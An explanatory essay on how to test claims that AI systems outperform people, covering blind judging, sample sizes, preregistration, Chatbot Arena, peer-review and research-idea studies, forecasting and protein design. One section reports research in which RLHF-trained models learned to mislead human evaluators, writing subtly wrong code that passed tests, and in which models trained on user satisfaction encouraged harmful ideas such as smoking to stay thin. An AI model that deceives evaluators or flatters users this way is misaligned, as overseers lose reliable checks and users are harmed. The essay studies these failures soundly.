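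WMT has since adopted much of this advice. Its 2025 competition used professional annotators and source texts several paragraphs long to evaluate 60 systems, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The organizers had released an automatic ranking a few months earlier, but *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose their outputs, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

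The latest results, from October 2026, don't show how systems compare with human translators. People rated 46 systems, according to 网易's *WPS翻译14个方向登榜WMT26评测报告* (2026), a Chinese news report about one of the entrants. But any reference translations are machine output that people have corrected or software has selected, according to the organizers' description of a companion task that uses the same data (WMT, 2026). Such references keep much of the machine's wording, so they can't serve as a human baseline. A developer who wants to claim parity would have to commission human translations and add them to the comparison without telling the judges.

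### Choosing the judges and what they see

The judges should be people who could do the task themselves or who routinely use the results, and they should have no connection with the system. General expertise may not be enough, because a specialist in computer vision may not notice that a review of reinforcement learning leaves out the most important paper. *LitReview Arena* (2026), by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, compares AI-written literature reviews with human drafts. Its judges were 105 researchers who listed their fields, publications and the papers they knew, and each judged only topics in their own area.

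Judges also need the material the output is based on, such as the full source document for a translation, the original text for a summary, or the manuscript for a peer review. Without it, they can judge how convincing the output sounds but not whether it is right.

To hide authorship, researchers should remove names and obvious traces such as a chatbot's opening pleasantries, put all outputs in the same format, and randomize which one appears on the left. AI writing often remains recognizable by its habits, so after the last judgement the researchers can ask the judges to guess which outputs came from the system. If 90% of the guesses are right, the evaluation was not effectively blind, and a preference for or against the system's outputs may reflect attitudes to AI.

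Style is harder to handle. If judges reward length or confident phrasing, researchers can compare only outputs of similar length, or have all the outputs rewritten in one style. They can also adjust the results statistically, by estimating how much style contributes to each win:

log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + β × (style of A − style of B),

where style might be length or the number of bullet points, and β is how much the judges favour it. The adjustment is only appropriate where style is irrelevant to the claim. In a test of fiction, removing the effect of style would remove much of what makes one story better than another.

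### Comparisons, ratings and ties

Judges can choose between two outputs or rate each one separately. Choosing is more consistent, because two people with different standards may still agree on which output is better. But a system can win every comparison if the human work is poor. Ratings show how good the outputs are and how much they differ, though judges use the scale differently and their standards may change as they go. Marking individual errors, as Freitag's translators did, takes longest and gives the most useful information.

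Some methods combine comparing translations with scoring them. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) has people evaluate several translations of the same text at once, building on a method in which annotators highlight errors and then give a score. WMT (2026) planned to use contrastive evaluation for this year's competition and to have people rate every system except the obviously bad ones, instead of first using automatic scores to drop the weaker ones.

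Judges who compare pairs of outputs should be able to declare a tie, and ideally to say that both outputs are bad. How researchers count ties can change the main result. If a system wins 12 comparisons, loses 8 and ties 80, its win rate is 60% when ties are left out and 52% when each tie counts as half a win. The second figure better describes two nearly equal competitors, and a paper that reports the first should also report the number of ties.

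The time judges spend matters most when errors in the outputs are hard to find. The three experts who graded CycleResearcher's papers spent about half an hour on each, which is enough to notice weak reasoning but not to reproduce a result. Researchers should let judges take as long as they would in practice and record how long each judge takes.

Two or more judges should rate at least some of the outputs, so that readers can see how much the judges agree. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement. Low agreement may mean that the question was vague or that the outputs were about equally good. High agreement doesn't show that the judges were right, because they may all have been swayed by the same confident tone.

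### Fixing the plan beforehand

Each of these choices lets researchers pick the version that favours their system, so they should write down the plan before any judge sees an output, and preferably register it publicly. The plan should cover how they will sample the tasks, how many outputs the system may produce, who picks the one to be judged, what question the judges will answer, how ties will count, and which judges or answers they will exclude.

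The plan also has to specify when data collection will stop. If there is no real difference, researchers who test for one at the usual 5% significance level five times during a study, and stop at the first significant result, will still report a difference about 14% of the time. Researchers can try out different questions or instructions on judges in a pilot, as long as the final evaluation uses new outputs.

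### How many comparisons are enough

If a system and people are equally good, judges should prefer the system in about half of the decided comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference rate p at the 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

independent pairs:

| True preference rate | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
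| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |

Ties increase the number of pairs needed. If a fifth of comparisons end in a tie, detecting a 60% preference among the rest takes about 240 pairs instead of 190.

"Independent" means that each judgement is about a new pair, and ideally comes from a new judge. When k judges each evaluate the same N pairs, the Nk judgements are worth about

Nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

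independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between judgements of the same pair. With three judges per pair and ρ = 0.3, replacing 194 independent judgements takes about 310, spread over 104 pairs. That may still be a sensible trade when outputs are expensive, as research papers are. When outputs are cheap, it is better to give each judge different pairs. Recruiting more judges also helps, because a hundred judgements by one person mostly reveal that person's taste.

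A claim of parity needs a different test. Under the 2018 definition, a system reaches parity if a study finds no significant difference, which is more likely when the study is small. If judges really prefer the human work 60% of the time, a study with 50 pairs will miss the difference about three times in four. Hassan's study was much larger, but the definition would let others claim parity from a few comparisons.

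It is better to decide in advance how far the AI could fall short and still count as "as good as people", and then show that its true deficit is smaller. If the researchers would accept people winning up to 55% of the time, and the AI and people really are equal, they need about 785 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that people's true win rate is below 55%.

### When approval was the training reward

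Human judgement is a held-out test only if the system was not trained on similar judgements. Developers have trained many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually with a reward model. If the final test asks similar people whether they approve of the outputs, it scores the system on its reward again, even though the judges have never seen those outputs.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on rewards that stood in for human approval, then tested how well people could judge the models' answers. People had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers checked their decisions against known correct answers. After training, the models were better at convincing people but not at doing the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for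 questions about a long text and by 18.3% for programming problems.

Although nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, in the programming task they learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. Their code also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for.

A simple calculation shows how approval can rise when quality doesn't. Suppose that a share c of answers is correct, and that judges accept all of those plus a share f of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then

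c + (1 − c)f.

Suppose half of a system's answers are correct and the judges approve all of those. If f, the share of wrong answers they approve, rises from 40% to 60%, overall approval rises from 70% to 80% although the system is no more accurate. The people it competes with haven't practised on the judges, so their f stays the same.

Later work suggests that the damage depends on the situation. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 small language models on the satisfaction of simulated users, half of whom wanted approval for bad ideas. Some models learned to encourage those users, in one example telling an aspiring fashion model to take up smoking to stay thin. Larger models did this less when the chatbot acted as a life coach, but more when it was a general-purpose chatbot.

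To avoid scoring the models with the judge used to train them, Eshuijs and colleagues used a separate model judge and checked its scores against those of three human annotators. Because the users were also simulated, the experiment shows what effects training on satisfaction can have, but not how often those effects occur with real people.

Researchers can't easily avoid models trained on approval, but they can use judges who work differently from the people whose approval trained the model. An expert with an hour and the source documents will make different errors from a crowdworker choosing the nicer of two answers. It also helps to include some tasks with known answers, so that researchers can measure f for the system and for people.

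### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, is the best-known ranking based on human votes. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated d points above another should win about

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their decided contests. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

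In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put Llama 4 Maverick in second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimized for conversation, not the version people could download. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, changed its rules, and said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized for human preference.

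Voters preferred the experimental version's chattier answers, so the rating was a valid measure of what Arena voters like. The experimental version fell to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for style, such as length and formatting. The bigger problem was that readers took its rating as evidence about a different model.

Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before the launch. They argued that being able to test many versions and publish only the best gave some companies an unfair advantage. LMArena disputed this, saying that it invited all developers to submit more models and that those who chose to submit fewer had not been treated unfairly.

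Even if everyone can submit unlimited versions, the winner's curse still inflates the winning score. With 27 equally good versions and a random error of 10 points in each rating, the top scorer's rating would be about 20 points too high. A 20-point gap corresponds to only about 3 percentage points in win rate, so luck alone can't explain a fall from 2nd to 32nd. Repeated testing also shows developers what voters like, and they can adapt their versions to it.

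### The Harvard peer-review study

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), a Harvard working paper from October 2026, offers a better-designed comparison. It compares reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with reviews by paid experts who had worked for rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on drafts before journal submission. It covers 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, since ten manuscripts had two.

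The human baseline was unusually strong. Specialists in the field chose the reviewers, who were well paid and could expect more work if they did well. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

King and Worthington also avoided most of the circularity problems. Claude wrote one review per manuscript in each of two conditions, so nobody picked the best of many. In one condition it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and in the other it had web search and a prompt written specially for it. King and Worthington wrote that prompt before any judging, didn't include the judging criteria in it, and never adjusted it in response to scores. The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both presentation orders.

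GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in all 132 pairs that had a consistent winner. One figure in the paper appears to show 134 out of 134, as EconoTimes noted in *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). A result this lopsided might reflect a bias toward the way language models write. King and Worthington therefore had Claude rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing their points. The rewritten reviews still didn't win, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Claude's reviews also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length.

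Three former editors of major journals then each judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews. They didn't know that one review in each pair came from an AI model (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

If the 30 judgements were independent, the 95% interval around this 87% would run from 69% to 96%. But the editors appear to have judged the same ten pairs. If one pair included a poor human review, all three editors would probably vote against it, and that one review would count three times. By the formula for repeated judgements, the 30 are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 2ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between editors' judgements of the same pair. That number ranges from 30 (if ρ = 0) to 10 (if ρ = 1).

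The editors' reported agreement was 80%, but two editors who each chose the AI review at random 87% of the time would agree 77% of the time. This small excess over chance gives a rough estimate of 0.13 for ρ, which makes the 30 judgements equivalent to about 24 independent ones. With only ten pairs, the true correlation could be much higher.

With 4 votes for human reviews and 80% agreement, the editors must have been unanimous for the AI review in seven pairs, preferred it by two to one in two, and preferred the human review by two to one in the last. Counting each pair once gives the AI reviews 9 wins out of 10, with a 95% interval from about 55% to nearly 100%. The preference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Three people are also a small sample of editors. One never chose a human review, and the other two chose one in 4 of their 20 combined judgements.

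新智元 highlights that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another (80%). This is less impressive than it sounds, because 26 of the editors' 30 votes went to the AI review. If GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in all ten pairs, a judge that always chose the AI review without reading anything would have agreed with the editors just as often.

A more serious limitation is that the editors hadn't read the manuscripts. Li (2026) argues in *Is AI review better than human review?* that they couldn't assess a review's scientific depth without reading the manuscript closely. Erz adds in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (2026) that the editors may not have been specialists in the subjects, and that a language model generated the dimensions on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews. He still considers the study honest and its checks extensive.

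King and Worthington answered part of this objection by having a model check individual statements in the reviews against the manuscripts. The model marked a statement as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. It did so in 152 of 956 checks of human reviewers' statements (15.9%), compared with 57 of 1,039 for Claude working without tools (5.5%). People re-checked 90 of the verdicts and agreed with 87, and the other three had all wrongly counted against Claude. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports a separate check in which GPT-5.5, given the full manuscripts, still chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

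So there is good evidence that Claude's reviews were more accurate. But accuracy alone doesn't make a review useful, since a review can be correct throughout and still miss the paper's fatal flaw.

Authors know their own manuscripts best, but other studies that asked them to judge reviews have reached different conclusions. Li describes one in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In a survey on AI reviews of about 23,000 conference papers, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. They said the AI reviews' main faults were weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length. Authors may also be biased towards whichever review asks them to do less.

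rapidPeer is meant to improve papers, but King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews did so. To test that, researchers could randomly assign each draft an AI or a human review, let the authors revise it, and have specialists rate the revised papers without knowing which kind of review each had received. The existing study supports the narrower claim that Claude's feedback on mostly social-science drafts was more accurate than paid experts' feedback and that three former editors usually preferred it.

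### Experts and ordinary readers

In creative writing, the choice of judges can decide who wins. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested this in a preregistered study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Three AI systems and writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and lay readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

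When the AI systems worked from instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and lower values favour the human writing. Lay readers' preferences were mixed, so a developer who had recruited only lay readers might have reported that AI writes about as well as trained writers.

When Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts switched to preferring the AI passages for quality (odds ratio 1.87) and, much more strongly, for fidelity to the author's style (8.16). Lay readers shifted in the same direction. The fine-tuned passages had fewer clichés and other typical AI habits, which seem to be what the experts had disliked before.

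Expert readers are therefore not simply prejudiced against AI, and "AI writing" is too broad a category for a claim about either group. The result also applies only to short imitations of known authors, because imitating a style convincingly for 450 words doesn't require keeping a plot coherent for 300 pages.

Lay readers are the right judges of whether people will enjoy a story, but a claim about literary quality needs experts. If the two groups disagree, a paper should report their ratings separately, because an average would depend mostly on how many of each the researchers recruited.

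### Where human drafts still won

*LitReview Arena* applies many of the design choices above to literature reviews, which researchers write regularly. Experts saw two drafts of a review side by side, in random order and without names, on a topic in their own area. They chose a winner, a tie or "both bad" on each of five questions, such as whether the draft cited the right papers and whether it identified research gaps that weren't obvious. They also had to explain their choices in writing. The instructions warned them not to overvalue fluent prose or a long list of references.

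When judges were asked which draft would be a more useful starting point for a researcher, they chose the AI draft over the human one in 208 of 904 decided contests, or 23.0%. Chance can't explain the human lead over that many contests, even if repeated judgements considerably reduce the effective number. The best AI system, GPT-5.2, had a rating of 1,449 and the human drafts had 1,669, which by the usual formula gives GPT-5.2 a win rate of about 22% against them.

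The human lead varied between questions. GPT-5.2 came within 30 rating points of people on whether citations supported the claims, but trailed by 180 on how well the draft organized the field. On suggestions for further research, the best system, Sonar Deep Research, trailed by almost 200.

The topics came from published surveys with more than 50 citations each, so if the human drafts were those surveys, some experts may have recognized them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were among the strongest systems tested, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released considerably better models, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

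Zhao and colleagues also found that ordinary model judges ranked the systems quite differently from the experts, with a correlation of about 0.47. They used the experts' choices to build a better judge, LitJudge, which reached about 0.79, and they suggest using it to train literature-review systems. If developers train on LitJudge's score, a new panel of experts would need to check any later claim that a system beats people on it.

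## What evidence to require before crediting the claim

A blind evaluation shows which work the judges preferred, not whether the work was correct or whether anyone was better off for using it. Authors should limit a claim that AI beats people to what they tested, and many don't. In their audit of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues found that 27 of 90 studies (30%) presented a broader scope than they had tested. Among the 22 of these studies that a person had also coded, the share was 55%. Some of the gaps were in statements of motivation, so not all are overclaims.

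### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Wording | Evidence to require | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | The system scores higher than people on the development score | Both scores calculated by the same rule, every use of the score in development, and the number of attempts on each side | A human score from a different test or scoring rule |
| Held-out | The system does better than people on new tasks | Held-out tasks, an independent grader, and people with comparable time, attempts and incentives | New tasks graded by the development judge or a close relative of it |
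| Preference | Qualified people prefer the system's work | Blind judges who know the subject and have the source material, a plan fixed beforehand, and enough independent comparisons | Approval from people like those whose ratings trained the system |
| Outcome | The system's work leads to better results | The same outcome measured for the system's work and for people's, after someone has used both | Predictions of success, or outcomes for the system alone |

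A paper doesn't need evidence for every row. In Go, winning is both the score and the outcome, so a metric claim is enough if it is only about Go. The rows also aren't strictly ordered from weak to strong. Running code can catch errors that a panel of expert readers would miss, so a held-out claim can have better support than a preference claim.

Three results from earlier sections show how the table works.

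CycleResearcher's results support only the claim that the best of 100 papers, chosen by the reviewer model that helped train the system, score higher on that model than accepted conference papers do. Human experts gave the system's papers low scores, which is evidence against any stronger claim.

There is evidence that the training methods of Anthropic's automated researchers are better than no treatment, which is close to a held-out claim. There is also evidence that their best methods outscored those of 28 human researchers, but that is only a metric claim.

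The Harvard peer-review study supports a claim about preference. At most, it shows that three former journal editors, who hadn't read the manuscripts, usually preferred Claude's reviews to those of paid experts, and that Claude's reviews contained fewer false statements. The study didn't test outcomes, such as whether AI reviews improve papers more.

### Two published standards

Chen and colleagues end their audit with a reporting standard that also ties the evidence to the claim. It separates claims about the product (that the final system is better than the one the developers started with) from claims about the process that produced it. To support a product claim, researchers should test the system on held-out tasks and explain how the final grader relates to the development judge. To support a claim that the process works reliably, they should run it at least twice from the same starting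 point and test each result. Only 20 of the 90 studies (22%) did so.

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ask for different evidence depending on how much the training still relies on people, which they divide into five levels. At the lowest level, people judge each training example. At the highest, the system's tasks, rewards and practice environments develop together without continued human design.

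Every level requires held-out tests of what the system can do, and the higher levels add checks on the training. If a reward model or model judge supplies the reward, developers should measure that model's accuracy and bias on separate data. If the system also generates its own practice tasks, developers should compare the rewards with the results of an independent checker or occasional human audits.

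| | Chen and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the evidence | The claim | How much of the training still depends on people |
| Test tasks | Unused in any choice during development | Held out, with at least one test outside the training domain |
| Final grader | Explain its relation to the development judge, and check a model judge against a reference | Use a different judge, human ratings or a program |
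| Comparison at equal cost | Needed if authors credit the gain to their method | Always needed |

The two standards agree on the main point. Yang and colleagues call training with a model judge and then grading with one from the same family "a circular test." Both groups also want developers to test graders on outputs produced after optimization. Both treat missing evidence as a limit on what the authors can conclude, not as proof of failure.

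Yang and colleagues accept a different model judge as a more credible measure, while Chen and colleagues also want that judge to agree with a reference. The stricter rule is better, because judges from different companies can make the same mistakes. But Yang and colleagues sensibly ask for more evidence when training is more automated, because a system that learned from its own judgements has had more opportunity to drift away from what people want.

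The four-row table has no row for repeatability, which matters when developers make a claim about a method instead of one finished system. A claim such as "Our training method produces systems that beat doctors" needs evidence from more than one training run. To show that AI is better than people at improving AI systems, researchers should give both the same starting system and the same budget. Chen and colleagues describe one such test, AIDE², which compared an improvement agent found by AI with one engineered by people. After three runs each, the two finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers who ran it called the result inconclusive.

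Neither standard was designed for comparisons with people, and neither has a separate category for what happens when someone uses the output. Zhang and colleagues come closer in their survey of automated research. They rank claims at five levels, from looking plausible to making a scientific contribution, and the fourth covers both people's judgements and practical benefit. It is better to assess those two separately, because people can rate an output highly when using it does harm, or poorly when using it helps.

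### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Rating a plan partly means predicting what will happen when someone carries it out. A plan can read well and still fail, and a language model trained on human approval may be especially good at writing such plans.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much this matters for research ideas. In an earlier blind study, experts had rated ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as safety, coding and mathematics, and were meant to take no more than three months to carry out.

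For the new study, Si and colleagues recruited researchers to carry the ideas out. Each chose some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether it came from a person or the AI. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Forty-three people completed a project, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

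These are the average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after the projects:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | AI lead, before | AI lead, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | +0.87 | −0.17 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | +1.25 | −0.59 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | +1.17 | −0.66 |
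| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | +0.79 | −0.56 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.025.

The evidence that the human ideas were better is weaker. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas have a significant lead on everything in the table except novelty. But four or five reviewers judged each project, and their reviews aren't independent. If each idea is counted once, none of the human leads is significant. The study therefore supports the claim that the AI ideas' lead disappeared, but not that people have better ideas.

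The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the projects, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Afterwards, almost all reviewers considered the results. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned.

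Some AI ideas were also impractical. Six of them proposed studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. None of the human ideas needed this change. A plan to have native speakers rate the outputs had been a major reason for one AI idea's high excitement score. But leaving out all six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

Selection may have contributed too, because only the AI side picked its entries from a larger pool. Choosing among written proposals favours those that read well, and the first reviewers read the same proposals.

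The study has other limits. The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours on average, compared with 113), although reviewers rated the code quality equally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models, whose ideas may hold up better. The finding that experts' first impressions were a poor guide to how the research turned out is more likely to last. Scores before and after the projects correlated only weakly in most cases.

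Zhang and colleagues describe a similar result from MLRC-Bench, in which AI agents try to improve on existing methods in machine learning competitions. The correlation between the methods' innovation ratings and their performance was −0.06. The ratings may still have been accurate, since an original method doesn't have to work, but they couldn't replace running the methods.

The final scores in Si and colleagues' study are still people's ratings, but the raters judged finished work with results. Other fields can score work without human judges.

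### Outcome tests in forecasting

In a forecasting tournament, people and AI systems estimate the probability of events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can leak the answers. The tournament also doesn't require anyone to judge how convincing a forecast sounds.

A suitable scoring rule also makes it safe to train on the score. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

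p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

A lower score is better. The second term is luck, which no forecaster can change, so a forecaster can improve the expected score only by moving q closer to p. This means that the system is trained on the same thing we want from it, at least for the kinds of question in the tournament.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest comparison from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. The AI systems had been 20.03 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 behind in spring 2026.

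The difference of 0.26 has a p-value of 0.935, so it isn't evidence that either side is better, but it doesn't prove they are equal either. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval from a human lead of about 6.5 points to a bot lead of about 6. The data rule out a gap like the one in 2025, but not a moderate advantage for one side.

The result also depends on which bots represent AI. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals. If the organizers picked the ten best bots by their scores on the same questions, some of the ten-bot team's success is luck in selection, known as the winner's curse. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places.

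*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, so this human baseline is also strong. Together, the two sources support the claim that the best AI systems forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. They don't show how either group would do on questions about the next 30 years.

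### Outcome tests in protein design

A protein design program may predict that a new protein will attach to a target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cell, but only a laboratory experiment can establish whether it does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory evidence of binding for all five of its targets. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 proteins tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

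The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported a success rate of 19%. The 95% interval around OpenAI's figure runs from about 8% to 15%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the two rates come from separate experiments, and some targets are much easier than others. A fair comparison would test both programs' designs for the same targets in the same laboratory.

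In a second set of tests, GPT-6 models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, which is easier than inventing a binding protein. For six nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 of 182 new sequences bound. For five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments still bound.

OpenAI also reported scores on MotifBench, a computer-based test of whether a design contains a required structural feature. Of the designs by the company's newest internal model, 43.7% passed, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly fewer for GPT-6.2. OpenAI has no laboratory results for the internal model's designs on this test yet, so it can't claim that they work better in practice.

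None of these experiments compared AI with human protein designers, so they support the claim that GPT-6.2 can help to design proteins that bind, but not any claim that AI beats people. An outcome can also be a proxy for a later one. A protein that binds to its target may still be useless as a medicine, so a company that advertised better medicines would need results from patients.

### Judging work that is better than the judges'

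The strongest objection to this standard is that it relies on people to recognize superhuman work. If a system understands a subject better than every expert, the experts may mark its best answers as mistakes. A panel can recognize work up to its own level, and perhaps a little beyond, but it can't certify work far above it.

A simple example shows how serious this can be. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that an expert who is right 80% of the time marks a system by comparing its answers with the expert's own. If the system is right with probability a, and its mistakes are unrelated to the expert's, its mark will be

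0.8a + 0.2(1 − a).

If a system is scored against an expert's answers and 20% of those answers are wrong, a perfect system would get 80%, while one that copied the expert, mistakes included, would get 100%. Developers who trained a system on the expert's answers would be teaching it to match the expert rather than do better.

Experts sometimes disagree even about ordinary AI research. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas without knowing which system produced each one. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.57, and scores from GPT-6 Astra, used as a judge, correlated with theirs at 0.59. Agreement was lowest on soundness, which determines whether an idea will work.

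*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a similar test with finished research reports written by AI. Five people judged each of ten pairs, and any two of them chose the same report only 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time.

These figures show that agreement can establish little. If every expert independently picks the better report with probability q, two experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 58% then means q is 70%, and a majority of five experts would be right about 84% of the time. On the same assumption, GPT-5.5's 68% agreement with the experts would mean it picks the better report 95% of the time, making it a far better judge than they are.

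But GPT-5.5 would also agree with the experts this often if it shared their preference for a style of report unrelated to quality. We can't tell from the agreement rates whether it is a superhuman judge or has the same biases as people. The sample is also small, and the interval around the 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

There are several good replies to the objection, though each works only for some tasks.

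**Judges can have more time and better tools.** Checking a solution is often easier than finding it. First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gave five AI systems one attempt each at ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet published. About 30 expert referees then graded the answers double blind, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Similar refereeing can establish that an AI's proof is correct even if no person had found a proof before.

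This becomes harder as the work gets longer or less explicit. Few people could check a 2,000-page argument, and business advice doesn't come with a proof. Judges can use AI assistants, but an assistant may share the system's errors. Training a system on human approval also makes it better at misleading people, as the experiments with reading questions and programming problems showed.

Some results of an AI system's reasoning are easy to check even when the reasoning isn't. You can see that a Go program won without understanding its strategy. An expert who can't follow a system's theory of a disease can still test whether the drug it recommends kills the diseased cells. But such tests usually cover only part of a task. A system may be excellent at the parts with a measurable result and poor at the rest, especially if developers trained it on those measurements.

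When a system and a panel of experts make conflicting predictions, later events can show which was more accurate. A single success isn't enough, since it may be luck, and developers can pick the one prediction out of hundreds that came true. The predictions therefore have to be recorded beforehand. Some outcomes also take decades, and for most decisions nobody finds out what would have happened with different advice. Researchers can address the second problem by randomly assigning people to AI or human advice, if the results arrive soon enough to be useful.

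Before trusting a panel, researchers can also test whether the judges' preferences predict the outcomes of older work, when those outcomes are known but hidden from the judges. The weak correlations in Si and colleagues' study suggest that experts who rate research proposals might do badly on such a test.

For some claims, none of these replies will work. If a system gives advice on a question that experts can't assess and that has no measurable outcome for 50 years, it may be superhuman, but nobody outside can know that yet, so the right response is to leave the claim open. Fiction is an easier case, because readers' reactions are a large part of what a story is for. A claim that readers prefer the system's stories is usually the strongest one available, and it is enough for most purposes.

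### The cost of waiting for evidence

A standard can also be too demanding. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system for generating research ideas, points out that carrying out an idea gives more direct evidence than rating it, but is expensive. The results also depend on the skill of whoever carries out the idea, not just on the idea's quality.

In their study, Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review. For 43 projects and 181 reviews, that comes to about $123,000, before computing costs and their own time. A large AI company could easily afford this, but many university groups couldn't, so a strict rule could favour companies with money over smaller teams with better systems.

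Automation may make this evidence less expensive to gather. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), language models both proposed research ideas and carried them out, but the results depended heavily on which model carried out the ideas. On a reinforcement learning problem, Claude 4.5 Sonnet ran 84% of its own ideas successfully, while GPT-5 ran only 42% of the same ideas. On a problem about training a small language model, the figures were 90% and 78%. A comparison between AI and human ideas would need an executor that is equally good at carrying out both. If developers train on the results, those results also become a development score.

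Delay is a more serious problem than money. A careful study may describe a system that nobody uses any more, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In forecasting, a reliable result from the second quarter of 2025 would have shown people well ahead, but it would have been badly out of date by the following spring.

Delaying the use of AI can also harm people. In 2026, after reviewing hundreds of studies, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in a medical journal that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors do, whether or not they use AI, in tasks such as diagnosis. If they are right, patients get worse care for as long as hospitals wait.

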